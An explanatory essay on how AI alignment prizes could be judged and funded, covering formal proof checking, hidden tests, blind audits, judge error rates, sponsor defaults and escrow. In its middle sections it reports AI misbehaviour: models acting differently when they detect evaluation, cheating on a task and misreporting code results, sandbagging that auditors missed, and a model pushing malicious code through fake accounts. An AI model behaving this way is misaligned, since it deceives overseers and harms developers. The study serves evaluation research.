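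The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how well formal verification can work. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code. No panel could read that much, but volunteers certified it by the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker processed the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

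Checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models found several in 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this unprompted, but still wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The Riemann proof also passed this checker.

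A more ordinary danger is a valid proof of the wrong statement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, says that in many cases nobody had yet systematically run the tests needed to interpret the code. According to a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a hurried judge could easily have assumed so. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research translated into Lean, says that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

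An alignment theorem also needs someone to check that its assumptions are true, which software can't do. A theorem about AI debate, for example, may assume that people judge simple claims correctly most of the time. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from this assumption, but only experiments can show whether people are that reliable.

### Hidden tests

Judges can run a training method or a lie detector on tests that entrants have never seen. This prevents entrants from memorising the answers and measures how well the method works on problems similar to those in the test.

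The test may still suit some models better than others. TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods, favours questions that GPT-3 got wrong. A different model could therefore score higher without being more truthful in general.

Testing can also miss rare failures. If a method passes 300 randomly chosen tests without a failure, the judges can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million times, they would need it to pass about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result applies only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

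### Models that notice the test

The second of those conditions is becoming harder to meet. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which describes its tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the technical report behind AISI's post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

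A model can wonder whether it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure does not mean that 96% of the results were misleading. Anthropic comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour by looking inside the model for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this influence a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic published little or nothing on how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better.

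A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated 34% of the time. When a line at the start of the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a judge who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the model's usual rate of cheating almost fivefold.

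Evaluation awareness also makes it hard to tell why a score improved. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real developer's software. Newer models behaved better in similar tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A prize panel would have to settle the same question before paying for a training method, probably with less access to the models.

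Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe it is in a simulation. This is sensible advice for prize judges too. Good behaviour deserves less weight then, because the model may have behaved well only because it thought it was being observed.

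### Blind audits

In a blind audit, the judges plant flaws in some models, leave others clean, and see whether an entrant's method can tell them apart. The judges need many models to do this well. A method that finds eight of 10 planted flaws might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A hundred models would give a much better estimate but would cost about $1.3 million, at roughly the rate per model that Jane Street spent on computing for its three large models.

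A planted flaw may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. In December 2025 AISI published an auditing game in which auditors tried ten methods for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. The auditors could not reliably identify the sandbagging models, even though other researchers had trained them to sandbag.

Judges could give extra credit for faults that nobody planted. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge uncovered 18 real software flaws this way. A software flaw is fairly easy to confirm once someone points it out, but experts might argue for months about whether a model's odd answer was a lie.

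### Builders and breakers

Judges may miss a flaw because nobody has paid them to spend weeks looking for one. One proposal is to hold tournaments in which "builders" suggest ways to make an AI system safe and "breakers" try to show that the suggestions would fail. A judge moderates each match, then ranks builders and breakers separately. The best of each group go through to the next round, and both groups can win prizes.

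Under the proposal, people would compete anonymously and in writing, so that famous names do not sway the judges. A judge could watch two builders each face the same two breakers, so that neither builder loses only because of a strong opponent. If organisers held tournaments regularly, builders would learn which objections came up most often and would have to answer them.

A tournament always produces a winner, even if every proposal is hopeless, so it suits small, regular prizes better than a grand prize for a solution. Judges also cannot determine from written arguments how a trained model will behave.

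If the winning entry is a method that people can run, a sponsor could offer a bounty to anyone who breaks it. With a $500,000 bounty, someone who sees a 10% chance of finding a flaw has reason to spend up to $50,000 looking for it. If nobody collects, the method has at least survived some serious attempts, although the people who tried may have missed the same things as the judges.

### Trying it on the newest models

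A method that works on a small open model may do little for a large one, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4. So a judge would want to see the winning method work on at least one frontier model before paying the full prize.

Ideally, the company's engineers would apply the method using only the entrant's written instructions. This would show whether the method depends on steps the entrant forgot to mention. A second company could then repeat the test, in case the first had a commercial reason to report success.

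Even a successful replication can go out of date quickly. peralice wrote that models often keep cheating when it is obvious that they are in a test, and Fable 5.2 became an exception four days later. Judges can test a method on the best model available, but the sponsor probably cares more about later models.

### How often would good judges be wrong?

Suppose one entry in 100 is sound, and judges classify both sound and unsound entries correctly 95% of the time. Out of 10,000 entries, 100 are sound, and the judges accept 95 of them. They also accept 5% of the 9,900 unsound entries, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 accepted entries, or about 16%, are sound.

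| Situation | Accepted entries that are sound |
|---|---|
| One panel, with 1 entry in 100 sound | 16% |
| Two panels that must both accept, and make mistakes independently | 78% |
| Two panels, where the second accepts half of the unsound entries that got past the first | 27% |
| One panel, with 1 entry in 1,000 sound | 2% |

A second panel helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first panel's. Those mistakes may not be independent in a small field where most experts have read the same papers and share the same assumptions. A panel from another field might add more than a second panel of alignment researchers, even if the outside experts were less accurate individually.

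For 90% of the accepted entries to be sound, a single panel could accept only about one in every 1,000 unsound entries. Automatic proof checking can probably meet that standard, but a panel reading essays about alignment seems very unlikely to.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The 95% in this example is an assumption, and alignment researchers disagree about how well people can judge work in their field. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluating something is generally easier than producing it. People can compare two phones without being able to build one, and reviewing a paper takes much less work than writing it. Paul Christiano made a similar argument about research and development in general. If they are right, people could delegate much of alignment research to AI systems and check the results, and a prize sponsor could do the same with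 strangers.

John Wentworth replied later that year, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, that this intuition comes from problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as equations and passwords. In his counterexample from computer science, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will stop. The writer can choose a simple program, but the checker, like a prize judge, has to deal with whatever is submitted.

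Wentworth also gave a more everyday example, a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm air into the house from outside. Many buyers are satisfied because they feel the cool air near the machine and do not notice the problem. Christiano thought Wentworth was exaggerating the flaw, and Wentworth eventually tested a machine at home. Two careful people could not settle a question about an air conditioner just by discussing it, which is not encouraging for prize judges.

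Both sides can be right about different kinds of entry. Delaney points out that checking a mathematical proof is far easier than finding one, whereas judging a policy idea can be harder than coming up with it. Alignment research includes both kinds of work. The dispute matters most for methods that appear to work, where the judges have to notice a problem that nobody has told them to look for.

peralice's experiments include a case of this. An automated grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first thought the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. This supports Wentworth, because a knowledgeable person reading quickly was nearly fooled. It also gives Leike and Christiano something, since peralice did find the problem, and doing so was probably easier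 than solving the task honestly.

### Entries written by AI

AI systems can now write research reports much faster than people can check them. Xena reports three retractions among OpenAI's 722 papers, all because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, so a proof checker could not test them. One wrong sign can invalidate a long argument, and the judges of a prize would have to find such errors by reading.

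An entrant could unknowingly submit work in which an AI assistant has exaggerated or cheated. AISI treats its own counts of cheating by models during tests as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some cases.

For a $10 million prize, an entry that costs $1,000 to generate is worth submitting if it has more than a one in 10,000 chance of winning. If cheap entries increased the total from 100 to 1,000 and none of the added entries were sound, the share of accepted entries that were sound would fall from 16% to 2%, as in the last row of the table. At 10 hours per entry and $250 an hour, the cost of judging would rise from $250,000 to $2.5 million, and judging them all would take one person about five years.

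A sponsor could ask for a deposit and return it to everyone whose entry passes a first check. A deposit of $5,000 would discourage mass submission but also keep out some students and independent researchers. Requiring code that reproduces the main result would be fairer, and a computer could then reject many bad entries before a person had to read them.

AI systems could do some of the judging too, as Delaney suggests. But entrants could use the same models to rewrite an entry until it passed, so the judges should keep their choice of model secret and have people investigate any entry that might win.

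### Paying after a delay

A sponsor can wait for other experts to scrutinize a solution before paying. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must first appear in a refereed journal or another outlet that the institute accepts, then survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians. If the institute thinks the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the subject. The institute may reconsider a rejected solution if new information appears, but only after another two years.

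The institute does not accept entries directly, so journals do most of the early filtering at their own expense. The same rule would help protect an alignment prize from a flood of AI-written entries. The institute's rules on secrecy would be a poor model for alignment. Authors have no right to an explanation, and the institute normally keeps its deliberations confidential for 50 years. An alignment sponsor trying to win outsiders' trust should publish its reasons.

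The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an unusual test of these rules. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge released it as code with a four-page note instead of a paper, though *The AI Era of Mathematics* (Zhou, 2026) reports that a 940-page text appeared within hours. The two-year wait starts only when a qualifying outlet publishes a solution, so the institute cannot award the prize before late 2028.

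The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026) calls the formally verified proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but announces no award. It says the journey to "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute acknowledges that it wrote its rules when formal verification was much less developed, but it still sees value in an unhurried evaluation.

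Waiting two years will barely increase confidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true, since the computer checks have already established that. The wait can still show whether mathematicians come to understand the proof, which is one of the things the institute wants to reward. An alignment sponsor has a stronger reason to wait, because new models will appear in those two years and a method might fail on them.

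Suppose the sponsor in the earlier example pays $2 million when the panel accepts an entry, and another $8 million two years later if nobody has broken the method. If breakers find the flaw in 80% of the unsound entries that got past the panel, and wrongly discredit 5% of the sound ones, about 48% of the surviving entries would be sound, up from 16% of all accepted entries. The sponsor would spend an average of about $3 million on unsound work per accepted entry, compared with $8.4 million if it paid the full prize at once.

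The delay makes the prize worth less to an honest winner. To a team that discounts the future at 10% a year, $8 million in two years is worth $6.6 million today. Paying part of the prize at once reduces this loss and lets the team continue its work. A company can use the method before the final payment, but if dangerous models arrive within the two years, the final verdict will come too late to prevent a mistake.

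### In-house teams have the same problem

A company's own alignment researchers also have to decide whether their methods work, and they may try dozens of ideas on the same tests. If 50 worthless methods each have a 5% chance of passing a test, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass. A researcher who remembers only the successes can mislead the company without intending to.

Usually no outsider checks the decision. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but that review is not very independent. METR also reviewed the assessment, though Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could find weaknesses in the company's argument, but they could not look for evidence the company hadn't collected. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

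In-house teams have some advantages as judges. They can look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, and they can keep watching it after its release. They also don't have to declare a winner on a particular day. A prize sponsor usually can't get its money back if the winning method later fails, but a company can adopt a method provisionally, keep its other safeguards, and drop the method if it stops working.

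A company could also borrow the practices of a well-run contest. One group of employees could keep a set of tests secret from the people developing alignment methods, plant flaws in models for those developers to find, and earn bonuses for breaking the methods. This would probably cost little compared with training a frontier model, but it would only help if the group could delay a release when a method failed.

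## What if the promised money or computing power never comes?

A prize winner depends on the sponsor still being able to pay. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments about AI risk. FTX filed for bankruptcy seven weeks later.

### The AI Worldview Prize

The fund wanted to find out whether its beliefs were wrong. It estimated a 15% chance of disaster through loss of control if anyone developed artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less) by 2070. A published analysis that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, said the sums were also large because the fund wanted "bold and decisive tests of prize-based philanthropy".

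To make the judging fair, the fund planned for an outside company to choose a panel of successful forecasters, who could recommend prizes for entries it had wrongly passed over. But the terms gave entrants almost no protection if the money never came. The fund kept the final say over every award and allowed no appeal. Entrants also had to agree that FTX's charity would not be liable to them for any damages connected with the contest. Most had to publish their work to qualify, so the fund could read and use it before paying anyone.

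The fund's staff resigned as FTX collapsed. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they said they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note to the contest announcement saying that the prizes now seemed very unlikely to be paid. The deadline was still six weeks away. A jury later convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder and the fund's main donor, of fraud.

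People with grants were also at risk. The American Bankruptcy Institute describes some of them trying to repay the money before anyone could order them to. But a grantee who was waiting for a first payment could decide not to start, while a contestant who had finished an essay had already done the work.

Within weeks, Open Philanthropy announced its own contest for early 2023, partly because it did not want that work to go to waste. It accepted anything posted since September 23, 2022, but stressed that this was a new contest, with different judges and less money. The top prizes were $50,000, a thirtieth of the Future Fund's largest.

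Open Philanthropy paid $225,000 in replacement prizes, more than the $195,000 the Future Fund had guaranteed (three prizes of $50,000 and three of $15,000). Entrants who had counted only on that minimum lost little except time, but those who had worked for seven weeks in the hope of $1.5 million could now win $50,000 at most. No entrant could have known that another rich funder would care about the same questions. The Future Fund's collapse also ended its test of large prizes before the test had produced any results.

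### Britain's second round

Grant programmes can end even when the funder is solvent. When the UK government announced the Alignment Project's first 60 grants in February 2026, it said that a second round would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute later wrote on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to run other academic grants. It gave no reason.

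This was a much smaller failure than the Future Fund's. The institute awarded the first round, and nobody had done research expecting to be paid from the second. But a university group may have put off hiring or turned down other money while it waited. A young researcher who finishes a doctorate in the summer can't easily wait another year, especially with a job offer from an AI company. The institute recommended grants of six months to two years for most projects, which makes such gaps more damaging because a team needs its next grant soon after starting the first.

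### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made a much larger promise to its own researchers. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and then run it on a vast scale, which would require a lot of computing power.

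*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the company's alignment team never received anything close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

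Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people after 10 months. Bloomberg reported that the company would fold the work into its broader research (Goldman, 2024).

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike wrote under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so there is good evidence of a shortage, though less evidence of its exact size. The sources disagreed about when it began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If the five are right, the team's access to computing power depended partly on Sutskever's standing with Altman.

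The pledge was also very hard to check. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how it would count the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of it in the last year. And since the pledge covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, its share of the total would shrink as the company added more.

| Reading of the pledge | Share of first year's computing | Second year | Third year | Fourth year |
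|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

On the last reading, nobody could prove before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its word. In the announcement, OpenAI had also promised the computing power for work on the problem, not just for the team, and had said that many teams would contribute, so it could count work done elsewhere in the company. None of this explains why executives kept refusing computing power to the team they had called their main research bet.

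Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match each new model. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work for the more powerful ones to come. The team had been set up for those later models, though the emphasis on testing may have been a reasonable research judgement, and the 2023 announcement had warned that priorities would change.

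In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said that new monitoring had added about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). It had also paused some frontier training. The 20% figure covers monitoring of OpenAI's existing models, so it does not fulfil the 2023 pledge, even belatedly.

### The teams that followed

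OpenAI has broken up other teams with similar names, though these cases are weaker evidence than they sound. Its AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world could handle AI as capable as people. OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned, according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*. Brundage wrote that no frontier company was ready, but also said he had done what he set out to do at OpenAI and expected to have more influence outside it. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision, and his colleagues moved to other teams.

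The Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI described the team as a support function that helped staff and the public understand the company's mission. Despite its name, the team does not seem to have done alignment research. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation and said the employees would do similar work in their new roles.

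Outsiders cannot always tell whether a team still exists. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Counting closed teams therefore exaggerates the problem. Superalignment is the only one for which there is good evidence that the company failed to deliver resources it had specifically promised. The reorganisations still matter to anyone deciding whether to join a company for a four-year project.

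### Why promises fail

A sponsor may be unable to pay, as FTX was. A solvent sponsor may prefer not to pay once it has the winner's method, as John Harrison found with the Board of Longitude. It can also avoid paying without openly refusing, by interpreting the winning condition more strictly than entrants expected. If the sponsor has the final say, nobody can easily tell whether it is acting in bad faith or applying high standards.

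A sponsor that wants to run more contests has a reason to pay, since researchers will not enter the next one if it cheats them. Suppose being trusted is worth $1.5 million a year to a sponsor that discounts the future at 10% a year. If it plans to run contests indefinitely, its reputation is worth $15 million, so it would be foolish to give that up to avoid paying $10 million. If it plans to close in three years, its reputation is worth only $3.7 million. A donor who offers one grand prize and then leaves the field has even less to lose.

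Every quarter, a company is tempted again to withhold the computing power it promised, because chips that run alignment experiments can't train the next product at the same time. If a rival releases a better model, those chips become more valuable to the product teams, but the alignment experiments don't become more valuable. OpenAI was also losing money when it closed these teams. NBC DFW reports that in 2024 the company expected to lose about $5 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion.

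Employees can do little if the promised computing power never comes, because their contracts usually guarantee only a salary. Contestants who don't get paid can at least say so in public, but complaining was risky for OpenAI's employees. Kahn describes exit agreements that let the company take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never used this power, that the clause embarrassed him and that the company was changing its paperwork.

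Moving people can also be the right decision, as it may have been when Anthropic's interpretability team changed its goals. Readers can judge a reorganisation by comparing how much staff time and computing power the company gives to alignment as a whole before and after it.

### What doubt costs a sponsor

In the earlier example, a $10 million prize attracted eight capable teams, each spending $1 million with a 20% chance of success. If the teams see a 30% chance that the sponsor will default, the prize is worth only $7 million to them. Only four teams then enter, so the chance of a solution falls from 83% to 59%.

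| Chance of default that teams expect | What a $10M prize is worth to them | Capable teams that enter | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10M | 8 | 83% |
| 10% | $9M | 7 | 79% |
| 30% | $7M | 4 | 59% |
| 50% | $5M | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | $4M | 0 | 0% |

Doubt about payment keeps teams away even when the sponsor is honest. If teams see a 30% chance that the sponsor will default, it would have to promise about $14.3 million to bring back all eight. A sponsor that kept this promise would pay $11.9 million on average, instead of the $8.3 million it would pay if teams trusted it. Removing the doubt is therefore worth up to $3.6 million to an honest sponsor. The larger promise might not work anyway, because teams that doubt a sponsor has $10 million are unlikely to believe it has $14 million.

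If the teams suspect nothing, all eight enter and spend a total of $8 million. When the sponsor then defaults, the teams bear the whole loss, and they are suspicious of the next sponsor.

In-house researchers keep their salaries even if the company breaks its promise, so fear of a broken promise is less likely to stop them from starting than it is to deter prize entrants. It may still lead them to leave. Kahn reports that at least six other safety researchers had left OpenAI in the months before Superalignment closed. Four attempts inside a company, each with a 40% chance of success, have an 87% chance of producing a solution. A 30% chance that managers will cancel three of the four partway through lowers that to 73%, and a 30% chance that they will cancel all four lowers it to 61%, about the same as for the prize.

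### Safeguards

Delaney advises prize sponsors to use a reputable organisation that is very unlikely to go bankrupt. That helps, but FTX looked rich and respectable to many people until shortly before it failed. Sponsors can also offer assurances beyond their reputation.

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it protects against | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow: an outside agent holds the money | Fees and lost investment gains | A change of mind or a later bankruptcy | The donor may have had no right to give the money |
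| Trust: independent trustees own and invest it | Legal and running costs, and the donor's loss of control | The same dangers, over many years | Trustees may invest or judge badly |
| Insurance: an insurer pays the winner | A premium above the expected payout | A sponsor too poor to pay | The insurer may dispute a vague winning condition |
| Binding contract, as in an AMC | Lawyers and very exact terms | A solvent sponsor that refuses to pay | A bankrupt sponsor |
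| Fixed deadline and extension rules | Money tied up for longer | A sponsor that stalls or stops early | The money may not exist |
| Published computing budget | Staff time and some commercial secrecy | Quiet cuts by a company | Nobody can force the company to reverse them |

For most large prizes, escrow or a trust is probably the best protection. Suppose a $10 million prize will fall due in five years, government bonds pay 4% a year, and the sponsor expects 10% a year from shares. The sponsor would have to put $8.2 million of bonds in escrow today, compared with $6.2 million of shares that would grow to the same amount if they returned the expected 10%. Escrow therefore costs about $2 million. If competitors feared a 30% chance of default, the sponsor could instead promise $14.3 million to make up for it. This would cost an honest sponsor an average of $3.6 million extra in five years,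 or $2.2 million today at the same 10%. Escrow is slightly cheaper than the larger promise and far more convincing.

Escrow would not have made FTX's money safe. In many countries, a court can recover gifts that a donor made while insolvent or with stolen funds, even from an innocent recipient. An escrow agent should therefore check where the money came from, and the sponsor should deposit it well before entrants start work.

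A trust suits a prize that may stay open for a decade, because trustees can replace a judge who retires or interpret a rule that no longer makes sense, whereas an escrow agent normally just follows instructions. But the more discretion trustees have, the more entrants have to trust them too.

Insurance, which backed part of the Ansari X Prize, works best when a win is unlikely. An insurer that saw a 10% chance of someone winning $10 million would charge somewhat more than $1 million, so a small sponsor could offer a large prize. For the prize in the worked example, which has an 83% chance of a solution, the premium would be more than $8.3 million and the sponsor would save little. An insurer would also want a winning condition as clear as the X Prize's two flights to a stated height. It would be reluctant to pay out whenever the sponsor's friends decided that alignment was solved.

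A binding contract can help entrants collect from a sponsor that has the money. The terms of the Future Fund's prize were nearly the opposite of a binding contract, since they left every decision to the fund and limited its liability. A sponsor could instead promise to pay if named judges find that an entry has passed a stated test, and let entrants take disputes to an outside arbitrator. This works only for problems the sponsor can specify, so a prize for "progress on alignment" would be hard to enforce.

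Deadlines need the same care. The Future Fund reserved the right to change or discontinue its prizes after three months. The organisers of the Google Lunar X Prize extended their deadline several times, and still nobody won. A sponsor could promise never to shorten a contest, and to extend it by a year if any team has passed a first test. The judges should have a deadline too, because if they never decide, the winner is as badly off as if they had refused the prize.

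Companies have fewer good options, but one is to publish how many hours of computing their alignment researchers requested, received and used each quarter, and on what kind of chip. Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026 is a small start. A company should also state whether its pledge is a fixed amount or a share of each year's total, and set a schedule that people can check every year. Publishing these figures would have exposed the Leike team's shortfall within months, though it would not by itself have given the team its chips.

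A stronger step would be to pay a cloud provider in advance for computing power that only the alignment team could use. Managers would probably resist, understandably, because they could not take the computing power back in an emergency. A prize sponsor gives up much less by locking away money it has already decided to spend.

### Investing the money until someone wins it

Prize money that is locked away can still be invested. Delaney thinks it could double, but that would take a return of about 15% a year over five years. Government bonds will not provide that, so a donor who wants that gain has to take risks with the prize money.

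Holding the money in AI company shares is especially tempting for donors who already own them. Suppose that a sponsor promises $10 million and sets aside $10 million of such shares, which over five years are equally likely to triple or to lose 80% of their value. The fund will be worth $16 million on average, but if the sponsor has nothing else to pay with, the winner will get $10 million if the shares triple and only $2 million if they fall. The prize is therefore worth an average of $6 million to entrants. Two capable teams enter, with a 36% chance of a solution, whereas the same $10 million in safe bonds would attract eight teams.

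Still, there is a serious argument for funding a prize with shares in AI companies. If AI advances quickly, the shares will probably rise, giving the sponsor more to spend when alignment is most urgent. If they fall because AI turned out less powerful than investors expected, a smaller prize matters less. But the shares could also collapse after a disaster caused by a misaligned model, or because governments restricted the companies in response. The sponsor would then be unable to pay for a solution when it was most wanted. A donor who works for the company might also lose their job, and with it any chance of making up the shortfall.

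A sponsor can guarantee a basic prize and still keep some of the possible gain from its shares. It could sell enough shares to buy $10 million in bonds, hold the rest, and offer the winner the $10 million plus a stated fraction of the remaining shares' value on the day of the award. Entrants could then decide whether to spend their own money based on the $10 million alone, and treat the shares as a bonus.
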